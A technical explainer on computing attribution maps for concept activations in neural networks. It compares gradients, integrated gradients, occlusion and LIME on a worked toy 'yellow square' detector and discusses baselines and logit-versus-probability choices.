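# Attribution maps for concepts: finding which inputs drive a concept's activation

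## What it means to explain why a concept activates

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer through many layers of arithmetic. Those layers often contain a number, the concept score, that people can read as a concept such as "wing is striped" or "wheel". An attribution map rates each part or property of the input by how much it contributed to the concept score. For a photograph, the map is usually a heatmap, and for a medical record, it is a ranking of the entries. People compute these maps to check whether the score depends on evidence relevant to the concept it is named after.

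*Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why it is useful to explain a concept's activation. A network learns to recognise shapes, and one of its concept detectors activates on a yellow square. The cause may be the colour, the shape, or both. A user who sees only the square and the high score cannot tell, and the difference matters because a detector that responds to colour alone would also activate on a yellow circle.

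The same paper describes a more troublesome case, in which half the positive training images contain a green circle and the other half a pink triangle, but all of them also happen to contain a yellow square. If the network can learn only two patterns per class, training pushes it towards the square, because that single pattern picks out every positive image. The network then classifies the training set perfectly by relying on a feature nobody intended it to use.

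Bontempelli and colleagues propose an attribution map for the concept itself, attr(c, x), where c is the concept detector and x is the input. The map can attribute the concept's activation to raw inputs, such as pixels, or to properties, such as colour, shape and texture. In an image of a yellow square, the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so even a perfect pixel heatmap highlights the square whether its colour or its shape activated the detector. Only a map over properties can distinguish these two cases.

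The map has to come after training because only the upper level of these models is easy to read. That level computes the score for a class as a weighted sum of concept scores, w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + …. The lower level, which computes each c(x) from pixels, is an ordinary deep network with no comparably readable formula. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore resort to post-hoc techniques, which probe a finished model from outside. They name input gradients (how fast the score changes when each pixel changes slightly) and LIME (which switches parts of the input off at random and fits a simple linear model to the results).

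The paper treats post-hoc explanations as second best because they can be unfaithful. Its preferred alternative, "conceptification", replaces the detector with a small concept-based model, so that "yellow square" becomes a weighted sum of "yellow" and "square". This helps where simpler concepts exist, but "yellow" then needs its own detector, which is also a black box. The paper reports no experiments on the idea.

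### Four kinds of concept score

Researchers obtain concept scores in four main ways. The most direct is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe as predicting concepts first and then using them to predict the label. People choose and label the concepts before training. If g is the part of the network that encodes the image and uₖ the part that predicts concept k, the score is

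cₖ(x) = uₖ(g(x))

The predictor u can be very simple. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), u multiplies the hidden features at each cell of a 16 × 16 grid by a learned filter and averages the results, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per cell. These contributions do not establish which pixels mattered, because the features in one cell can carry information from elsewhere in the image.

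A probe score needs no special training of the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of, for example, striped objects and a second set of random pictures, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations of one hidden layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector v. With h(x) for the hidden activations and b for a constant, the score is

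s(x) = v · h(x) + b

A positive score puts the image on the striped side of a flat boundary, but Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that such a boundary may not exist. For example, a network can cleanly separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows from one another even if no single flat boundary separates the striped tigers and zebras from the plain lions and cows. They instead use a density, which is high where an image's hidden representation lies closer to the striped examples than to the others.

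Prototypes take a different route. The network of Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, stores patches of training images in hidden-layer form and compares new images against them. For bird photographs the hidden layer is a 7 × 7 grid, and the score for a prototype p is that of the best-matching patch z:

s(x) = max over z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between patch and prototype, and ε is a small constant. A distant patch makes the fraction close to 1 and the score close to 0, while an exact match gives a large score, log(1/ε). One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the stored clay-coloured sparrow head and 1.447 against the Brewer's sparrow head. Nobody names the prototype in advance, so a person has to look at the stored patch and guess what it stands for, which causes the problem with the yellow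 square.

The last kind comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite hidden activations as a few active units out of many. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, apply one to an image transformer, a network that handles a picture as a set of patches. For the hidden activation h of one patch, the score of unit k is

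zₖ = ReLU(wₖ · (h − b))

where wₖ and b are learned and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The unit has a separate value at every patch, so anyone who wants a map must first pick the value to explain.

### The concept score takes the place of the class score

Attribution methods were developed to explain class scores, for example by finding the pixels that raised the score for "zebra", but they don't require the number being explained to be a class score. Bontempelli and colleagues write that there is "no substantial difference" between a model's output and one of its concepts. Brocki and Chung (2019) had already relied on this analogy in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, though Bontempelli and colleagues believed it was new. Working with a network that compresses and reconstructs images of faces, Brocki and Chung averaged the hidden representations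 of smiling faces, subtracted the average for the other faces, and used the result as a concept vector. Their only change to the attribution method was to take the gradient of the concept score, instead of a class score, with respect to the pixels.

In Crabbé and van der Schaar's general formulation, an attribution method assigns each feature i of an input x a score aᵢ(f, x), where f is any function that returns a single number. When f is the concept score s, the scores aᵢ(s, x) form the concept's map. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) applies nine attribution methods to concept targets in this way.

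Gradient methods need a score that varies smoothly, so Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute their density rather than the yes-or-no classifier they fit alongside it. A prototype's score is the maximum over patches, so the gradient passes only through the highest-scoring patch. When the ReLU holds an autoencoder unit at zero, the unit's gradient is zero everywhere and its gradient map is blank. LIME and occlusion (covering one region at a time and recording the fall in the score) avoid these problems because they only need to run the model on altered inputs.

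Concept maps appear to differ from ordinary class maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, and found correlations weaker than 0.25 on all three datasets. In digits, the maps for "loop" and "curvature" correlated with each other at 0.71, as one would hope, since both concepts depend on curved strokes.

Their prostate cancer example is more telling because the right answer is known. They trained a network to predict death from the disease using records of 171,942 men. Doctors compute a cancer grade from two Gleason scores, which describe the tumour tissue, and the network received those scores but never the grade. Probes found each of the five grades in the hidden layer with 90 to 100% accuracy, and the Gleason scores had the highest attribution scores for the grades. This is encouraging, though a record with a handful of entries is a much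 easier case than a photograph with thousands of pixels.

### What drives the concept, and what the concept drives

Readers who know concept vectors probably know them from TCAV, the method that Kim and colleagues built on them. TCAV measures something else. It takes the gradient of a class score with respect to the hidden layer and multiplies it by the concept vector:

S(x) = ∇(class score) · v

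A positive S(x) means pushing the hidden activations towards "striped" would raise the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. It is a single number for each pair of concept and class, and it does not provide a map of the image.

TCAV measures how a concept in a hidden layer affects the class score, while an attribution map for the concept shows which parts of the input activate it. Neither result implies the other. Suppose the vector for "striped" responds partly to savanna grass. TCAV could correctly show that the vector matters a great deal for "zebra" without revealing the response to grass. Conversely, a map could trace "striped" to the right pixels in a network whose zebra score doesn't depend on the concept.

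Some methods chain the two steps. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) starts from a detected object, traces its score back to a hidden layer, keeps only the component along the concept vector, and traces that component back to the pixels. The resulting map shows which concept evidence contributed to that detection. *FaCT* (2025), whose model is built so that its concepts can be traced to the input, also separates a concept's activation from its contribution to a class. In its experiments, maps of the two looked the same, so the distinction may matter less visually than it does in principle.

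### Three tests of a map

A map is faithful if it reflects what the concept score depends on. Researchers usually check this by changing the input and measuring the score. In an insertion test, Han and colleagues start from a blank image, add patches in the order the map ranks them, and record how quickly the score recovers. A deletion test removes the top-ranked parts first, and the score should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Both tests use images unlike those the network was trained on, and the results can change with the colour or blur used to fill the missing parts.

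Localisation is whether the map falls on the region that people have marked as showing the concept. One common measure, which Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, apply to concept bottleneck models, is a simple share:

localisation = positive attribution inside the marked region / all positive attribution

A useless map can still score above zero on this measure. If the marked wing fills a fifth of the picture, a map spread evenly over the whole picture scores 0.2. A deeper problem is that the measure is reliable only if the model detects the concept from the same part of the picture as people do. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) observe in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that a faithful map will get a poor localisation score if the model relies on the surroundings.

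A map is stable if it stays much the same after a change that should not matter, such as a new random seed or another reasonable attribution method. Kim and colleagues typically retrain each concept vector 500 times against fresh random images and discard concepts whose TCAV scores are inconsistent across runs. The same concern applies to maps, because each new vector produces a new map. Han and colleagues tried four attribution methods on the same autoencoder features and got different recovery curves, so the methods cannot all have ranked the patches the same way. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and occlusion measures the effect of a large one. Agreement is only weak evidence that a map is correct, since the map can highlight the same irrelevant shortcut every time.

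Doing well on one test is weak evidence that a map will do well on the others. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-scan classifier with an extra objective that rewards maps for moving with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The map's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Of three faithfulness measures, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the third stayed at 0.57. These results come from a single training seed and from maps for tumour classes, but the reasoning does not depend on the maps being for classes.

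### A bad map or a bad model

Yan and colleagues show a concept model that correctly predicts a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, but its attribution maps peak on the lamp's stem and on the background. The lamp's heatmap is consistent with two explanations. The network may recognise lampshades by the stems that usually come with them, or it may use the shade itself and the attribution method has highlighted the wrong region.

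When a concept's attribution map looks wrong, people often blame the model. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) concludes from post-hoc maps that the concepts in such models "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space". An experiment by Brocki and Chung shows why this kind of conclusion can be premature. They pasted blue squares into some face photographs and black squares into others, and built a concept vector for each colour. Both concept scores were clearly higher when the square was present, so the network had detected both. The map highlighted the blue square but only parts of the black one's edges, because the gradient calculation fails in very dark regions. Anyone who had only the map would have wrongly concluded that the network failed to detect the black square.

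Sometimes the model is at fault. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of bird photographs, the share of concept activations that peaked near the correct body part rose from 0.42 to 0.48 when the training labels described individual photographs instead of whole species. The measure was the same in both cases, so at least some of the misses came from training. The overlap score can also be at fault, though this is less obvious. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) describes a case where the map and model may both be sound, but the score cannot distinguish this from the opposite.

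To learn whether a concept score depends on a region, we have to test the score rather than improve the heatmap. Yan and colleagues do this by replacing the marked region with a mixture of blur and noise, doing the same to other regions of similar size in the same image, and comparing the changes in the score. They use this comparison to train their model, but it also works as a diagnostic. In a picture of a lamp, for example, if spoiling the shade lowers the "shade" score much more than spoiling an equal area elsewhere on the lamp, the network depends on the shade, even if the heatmap highlights something else. The comparison is needed because almost any damage to a picture can lower a score.

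## Computing the maps by hand: gradients and LIME on a yellow square

An attribution map is the result of a calculation, and different calculations can give different maps for the same concept score. The differences are easiest to follow on a detector small enough to work out on paper. Suppose the input is just two numbers between 0 and 1: y, which measures how yellow an object is, and s, which measures how square it is. Two detectors both carry the label "yellow square":

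A(y, s) = min(1, y + s)

B(y, s) = max(0, y + s − 1)

Detector A activates if either property is present, so it scores 1 on both a yellow circle (1, 0) and a blue square (0, 1). Detector B needs both properties, so it scores 0 on those two objects, and only B is correctly labeled a yellow-square detector. Both detectors score 1 on a yellow square (1, 1) and 0 on an object with neither property (0, 0).

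A photograph is harder to analyze because y and s aren't given as separate numbers, so a method that produces identical maps for A and B in this easy case is unlikely to distinguish them in a photograph.

### Gradients at the input

For a concept score c(x), the input gradient with respect to one input value xᵢ is:

gᵢ(x) = ∂c/∂xᵢ ≈ [c(x with xᵢ raised by h) − c(x)] / h, for a small h

*Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) proposed the gradient as a way to interpret any predictive model. The approximation on the right needs only the model's outputs, but it takes an extra run for every input value, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, finds all the gradients with one forward run and one backward run, but it requires access to the network's weights.

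At the yellow square, y + s equals 2. Detector A caps the sum at 1, so a slight change in y or s doesn't change its score, and its gradient is (0, 0). Detector B is above its threshold, where its score is y + s − 1, so raising either input by h raises the score by h. Its gradient is (1, 1).

The gradient distinguishes the two detectors, but A's map is blank even though its score comes entirely from y and s. A broken detector that always outputs 1 would have the same blank map. This problem is called saturation. The score has reached a flat stretch, where small changes to the inputs no longer change it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small network that computes the same function as A.

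Not every network saturates badly. Hechtlinger trained one to classify film reviews by their words and averaged each word's gradient over the test reviews. The average was 0.096 for "excellent" and −0.160 for "worst". He then used these averages as the weights of a linear classifier, which agreed with the network on 24,907 of 25,000 reviews. The network was evidently close to linear for this purpose, but because the gradients were averaged over many reviews, the result doesn't show that the map for any single review is right.

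Many methods multiply the gradient by the input:

xᵢ × ∂c/∂xᵢ

The idea of multiplying each gradient by its input comes from linear scores. If c(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, then wᵢxᵢ is exactly the amount that input i adds. For the yellow square both inputs are 1, so the multiplication changes nothing and the maps stay at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A's map totals 0 and B's totals 2, so neither adds up to the score of 1. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the product is a linear estimate of how the score would change if the inputs fell to zero, so the method implicitly uses a baseline of zero. They also note that the original rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score back through a network one layer at a time, give the same map up to a scale factor.

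Each pixel has three colour values, whose gradients can be positive or negative, so turning the gradients into a heatmap takes further choices. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, because the gradient's sign depends on context. Brightening a ball lowers the "ball" score if the ball is dark on a bright background, but raises it if the ball is white on a dark one. The researchers also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

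Their main proposal deals with the speckled look of gradient maps. Between two photographs that look identical to a person, they found that the gradient for a single pixel could swing sharply. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σ gᵢ(x + ε), with fresh random noise ε of standard deviation σ each time

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. For the yellow square, noise of 20% almost never brings y + s below 1, so the maps remain at practically (0, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. With noise as large as the whole range, the sum falls below 1 in about 24% of copies, and the maps become (0.24, 0.24) and (0.76, 0.76). With still more noise, both approach (0.5, 0.5). The amount of noise therefore determines how different the two detectors look. Smilkov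 and colleagues chose it by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with, and a tidier map does not necessarily reflect what the model computes.

Grad-CAM works on a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, which holds many grids of activations, each recording where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. With Fₖ(i, j) for the value of grid k at position (i, j), the map is

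αₖ = average over all positions of ∂c/∂Fₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖFₖ(i, j))

The weight αₖ measures how strongly grid k raises the concept score, and the ReLU removes evidence against the concept. The method needs one forward run and only part of a backward run. Its map is coarse (14 × 14 cells in two of the networks tested), and software stretches it to fit the picture.

In the concept model of Yan and colleagues, αₖ is the learned filter's weight up to a constant, so Grad-CAM returns the positive part of that model's exact cell-by-cell split. If y and s are two grids of one cell each, Grad-CAM gives that cell 0 for A and 2 for B. Grad-CAM can show where the object is, but it merges colour and shape into one number.

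### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the blank map by looking at more than one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image, and draw a straight line from it to the real input x. They average the gradient along the line and multiply by the distance each input has travelled:

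IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A computer approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass.

For the yellow square with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (α, α). Detector A's score is min(1, 2α). Its gradient is (1, 1) until α reaches one half and (0, 0) afterwards, so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Detector B's score is max(0, 2α − 1). Its gradient is (0, 0) for the first half and (1, 1) for the second, so the average is also (0.5, 0.5). Each input has moved by 1, so the final map is (0.5, 0.5) for both detectors. Averaging discards the fact that A's gradient is nonzero in the first half of the line and B's in the second.

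The attributions always add up to the change in the score:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = c(x) − c(x′)

This property, called completeness, follows from basic calculus. A small step dα along the line changes the score by Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂c/∂xᵢ) dα, and adding up these changes gives the total change. For both detectors, the attributions sum to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in score, 1 − 0.

Completeness also lets us check whether we used enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Detector A has a sharp corner. If we count the gradient at the corner as zero, its attributions total only 0.90 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100. A correct total is still a weak test of the map, since (1, 0) and (5, −4) would also pass it.

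No complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike can separate A from B. Swapping y and s changes neither detector, and both inputs go from 0 to 1, so they must receive equal shares. Since the shares must total 1, each is 0.5 for both detectors. The same is true of Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over every possible order of adding the inputs.

The formal case for integrated gradients relies on conditions of this kind. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it was the only method following a single path from baseline to input that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They prove replacement results under different conditions, one set of which includes completeness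 and a stricter symmetry rule. Such theorems narrow down how to divide a score fairly among the inputs, but a fair division can still hide how the inputs combine.

Integrated gradients can split the credit unequally even when both inputs are essential. A detector that needs both properties can also be written as min(y, s). If the square has slightly rounded corners, the input might be (1, 0.9), and the smaller value s sets the score all along the line from (0, 0). Integrated gradients then assign 0.9 to the shape and nothing to the colour, although the score would drop to zero without the colour. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Shapley values would split the credit equally, and call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective".

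### Occlusion

The formula for occlusion is a single subtraction, with a baseline value standing in for the covered part:

Occᵢ(x) = c(x) − c(x with part i replaced)

Removing the yellow from the yellow square leaves (0, 1). Detector A still scores 1, a drop of 0, while detector B falls from 1 to 0, a drop of 1. Removing the square shape has the same effect by symmetry, so the maps are (0, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. They match the gradient maps here, though the two methods can disagree in other cases.

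The zeros for A are correct, since removing the colour alone has no effect when the shape is enough to maintain the score. But they don't mean that colour is irrelevant to A. The same problem arises in a photograph whenever a model can use either of two regions, such as a bird's left or right wing, and the covering patch hides only one at a time.

Occlusion needs no access to the model's weights. Covering a 224 × 224 photograph with non-overlapping squares of 16 × 16 pixels takes 196 runs, plus one for the original. Moving the square 8 pixels at a time raises the total to 730. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that trying several ways of filling the square multiplies the number of runs. It describes a version by Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) that fills each square with several plausible samples and averages the resulting scores,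 and considers this the most promising approach of its kind but too slow for practical use.

### LIME and its kernel

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For an image and a concept score it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into segments, which are patches of similar colour.
2. Draw random masks z, where zⱼ = 1 keeps segment j and zⱼ = 0 replaces it with a fill colour.
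3. Run the model on each altered picture and record the concept score.
4. Weight each picture by its similarity to the original, using the kernel π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear formula b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … to the scores, choosing the values that minimise Σ π(z)[c(altered picture) − b − Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ]².

The fitted weights wⱼ are the map. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of segments in the formula so that people can read it. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the common image software instead adds a small penalty on large weights and uses 1,000 altered pictures by default. LIME needs no access to the network's weights, but it requires far more runs than a gradient.

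The yellow square has only four masks: both properties on, only y, only s, and neither. Their scores are 1, 1, 1, 0 for detector A and 1, 0, 0, 0 for detector B. If all four masks count equally, the fitted weight for y is the average score with y on minus the average with y off:

A: (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5

B: (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5

The weight for s is the same by symmetry, so LIME gives (0.5, 0.5) for both detectors. The fits differ only in the constant b (0.25 for A and −0.25 for B), which the map does not include.

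Now let the kernel count nearby masks more. If D² is the number of properties switched off, the full mask has weight 1, a mask with one property off has weight u = exp(−1/σ²), and the empty mask has weight u². Because y and s are interchangeable, both get the same fitted weight w, and the task reduces to drawing a straight line through the scores against k, the number of properties on. The slope of such a line is the weighted covariance of k and the score divided by the weighted variance of k:

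A: w = [2u²/(1 + u)³] / [2u/(1 + u)²] = u/(1 + u)

B: w = [2u/(1 + u)³] / [2u/(1 + u)²] = 1/(1 + u)

A very wide kernel makes u close to 1 and gives a weight of 0.5 for both A and B. With σ = 1 the weights are 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, and with σ = 0.5 they are 0.02 and 0.98. As the kernel narrows further, u approaches zero, A's map approaches (0, 0) and B's approaches (1, 1). The empty mask then has little effect on the fit, so the line follows only the drop from two properties to one, which is what occlusion measures. Narrowing the kernel therefore moves LIME's result from that of integrated gradients to that of occlusion.

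The software has a default kernel width, but its effect depends on the number of segments. The default kernel that Garreau and Mardaoui describe uses a distance of 1 − √(fraction of segments on) and the weight exp(−distance²/(2 × 0.25²)). With two segments, this kernel is very narrow, because a mask with one segment off has weight 0.50 and the empty mask has weight 0.0003. Ignoring the small penalty, LIME's maps are then about (0.001, 0.001) for A and (0.999, 0.999) for B. With 72 segments, as in one of their examples, the same kernel is very wide, because nearly every random mask switches off about half of the segments and so has a weight around 0.5.

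For a wide kernel, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the weight of segment j is

wⱼ = 2 × (average score with segment j on − average score over all masks)

They apply this to a detector that activates only if every part of a shape is present. If the shape covers p segments, each receives a weight of 1/2^(p−1), and their experiments on a handwritten digit came close to this value. The same formula gives the same weight for a detector that activates if any one of the p segments is present, because its average score is 1 with segment j on and 1 − 1/2^p over all masks. The two detectors therefore produce identical maps for a shape of any size. The weights also shrink quickly as p grows. For a concept that needs eight segments, each receives 1/128, and only about four of the 1,000 random masks keep all eight.

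*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) studies LIME for tabular data and reports that changing the kernel width can turn a positive weight negative. At very small widths, all the weights vanish. The paper recommends a large width, which avoids the erratic results but makes A and B look the same in the yellow square.

Garreau and Mardaoui also found that for smooth models, LIME's weights resemble integrated gradients summed over each segment. The two methods may therefore agree because their calculations are similar, so their agreement is weaker support for a map than it appears.

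Whichever kernel LIME uses, switching image segments on and off cannot isolate a property that is present in all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The same problem arises with a concept detector that responds to colour, and the remedy is to vary the colour itself, for example by repainting the yellow square blue.

### Comparing the maps

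The results for the yellow square, with what each method requires, are:

| Method | Needs the weights? | Runs for one map | Baseline | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | None | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | Zero, built in | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, 20% noise | Yes | About 50 forward and backward | None | About (0, 0) | About (1, 1) |
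| Grad-CAM | Yes | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | None | 0 in one cell | 2 in one cell |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Chosen by the user | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | No | 1 forward, plus 1 per region | Fill colour | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LIME, equal weights | No | About 1,000 forward for an image | Fill colour | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | No | About 1,000 forward for an image | Fill colour | Near (0, 0) | Near (1, 1) |

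No single row is enough to identify a detector. A map of (0.5, 0.5) from integrated gradients is consistent with a detector for which either input suffices, one that needs both, and one that averages y and s. A map of (0, 0) from occlusion is consistent with detector A and with a detector that ignores its input. Using both methods narrows the possibilities, because integrated gradients give (0, 0) for the detector that ignores its input and occlusion gives (0.5, 0.5) for the one that averages.

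A more direct solution is to look at the four scores themselves. The quantity

c(1, 1) − c(1, 0) − c(0, 1) + c(0, 0)

is −1 for A, +1 for B and 0 for any detector that just adds its inputs. It measures the interaction between y and s, which a map with one number per input has no room for. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients do not address interactions. Testing every combination takes 2ᵈ runs for d parts, so it is practical for a few named properties but hopeless for pixels.

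The methods disagree only because the score is nonlinear. The sum of the two detectors, A + B = y + s, is linear, and every method in the table that scores y and s separately gives (1, 1) for it. When several methods disagree about a real concept score, the score is probably far from linear between the original and altered images, so a single number per region won't fully describe how the score depends on that region.

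### Logit or probability

Many concept models compute an unbounded score ℓ, called the logit, and then squeeze it into a probability p between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). A user can compute a map for either number. For the plain gradient the choice hardly matters, since

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel, so the probability's map has the same pattern but is fainter. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once software rescales the colours, the two heatmaps look identical, unless p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The same applies to gradient times input and Grad-CAM.

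With integrated gradients, the factor changes along the path, so the pattern can change too. For example, a detector's logit might be −3 at the baseline. Colour raises it to 3 during the first half of the path to the yellow square, and shape raises it to 9 during the second half. The logit attributions are then 6 for colour and 6 for shape. The probability attributions are 0.91 for colour and 0.05 for shape, because p reaches 0.95 before shape begins to contribute. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies with different values of p, so its pattern can change for the same reason.

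Even when the logit is linear, LIME's relative weights can change if it is fitted to probabilities instead of logits. If ℓ = −4 + 8y + 4s, the weights for the logit are 8 and 4. Fitted to the probabilities with equal mask weights, they are 0.73 and 0.25, so colour looks almost three times as important as shape instead of twice. The ratio changes even more with occlusion, where removing the colour lowers p by 0.50 and removing the shape lowers it by only 0.02.

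Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to compute attributions for the logit, because attributions for the probability are misleading to compare between inputs. In their example the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is zero, where p = 0.5. An input of (50, 0) raises p to practically 1, and x₁ receives the whole rise of 0.5. An input of (100, 100) also raises p to practically 1, but the two inputs now share the rise, so x₁ receives only 0.25, half as much as before, even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

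Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally recommend probabilities. They consider classifiers with a softmax, which makes the class probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so two networks can output identical probabilities and still have very different logit maps. This argument also applies to concepts when the model must choose one, such as "red wing", "blue wing" or "black wing". It doesn't apply to a concept with its own sigmoid, because p then determines the logit exactly, as ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)).

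Experiments have not settled whether to use logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish near p = 1, and probabilities for integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests whether maps for class scores recover a trigger planted in the image, found roughly the opposite. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better on probabilities, and integration methods did better on logits. For a single concept with a sigmoid, the logit seems the better default for comparing photographs. If the model's next layer takes probabilities, the probability is the natural choice because the label then depends on it.

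### The baseline

Integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME all compare the input with a reference, and changing the reference can change the map completely. For the yellow square, the baseline (0, 0) gave (0.5, 0.5) for both detectors. If the baseline is instead a white square (0, 1), detector A already scores 1 there, so there is no change in score to attribute and its map is (0, 0). Detector B rises from 0 to 1 as the colour appears, so its map is (1, 0). This baseline separates the detectors because the maps now show only what yellow adds to something already square. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against.

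For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline of black or random noise. They advise checking that the baseline's score is near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole score. Black gives cleaner edges in the heatmap, but the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel on a black baseline, so black pixels receive no attribution whatever the network does. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a black camera, whose pixels almost certainly help a network to recognise it but receive no attribution. Very dark pixels receive little for the same reason. Brocki and Chung's map of the black square failed in a similar way.

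Yellow has the same problem, though it is harder to see. A pure yellow pixel has full red, full green and no blue. With a black baseline, the blue value doesn't change, so the blue channel gets zero attribution, even though the lack of blue is what distinguishes yellow from white. With a white baseline, only the blue value changes, so the blue channel gets all the attribution. Summing the three channels into a heatmap hides this difference.

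Gradient times input can similarly miss evidence of a particular colour, but that colour isn't always black. Image networks often subtract the average colour of the training pictures first, so an input value of zero represents mid-grey, and mid-grey pixels get zero attribution even when they are evidence for the concept.

LIME's image software causes a different problem by default, because it switches off a segment by filling it with the segment's own average colour. Switching off a uniformly yellow segment therefore changes nothing, and its weight will be near zero even for a detector that depends on it entirely. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) shows a related effect on whole pictures. In its example, the model's scores covered the full range with a fill of zero, but most stayed near the top with the average colour. Such lopsided scores led to poor maps.

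Black remains in current use. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, apply integrated gradients to concept activations with a uniformly black baseline and cite 50 to 300 steps as the standard range. Their network sorts pictures of cats, dogs and birds, and they treat each of 512 hidden units as a concept, without requiring that people can name it. They first search for a set of units sufficient to guarantee the predicted class whatever values the other units take, with no unit to spare. They then compute a pixel map for each selected unit k and add the maps up, using the weight wₖ that links the unit to the class:

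mapᵢ = Σₖ wₖ × IGᵢ(unit k)

The sum is valid because the integrated gradients of a weighted sum equal the weighted sum of the integrated gradients. Their main figures use Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which also compares activations with those on a baseline but needs only one backward pass. The appendix shows the version with integrated gradients.

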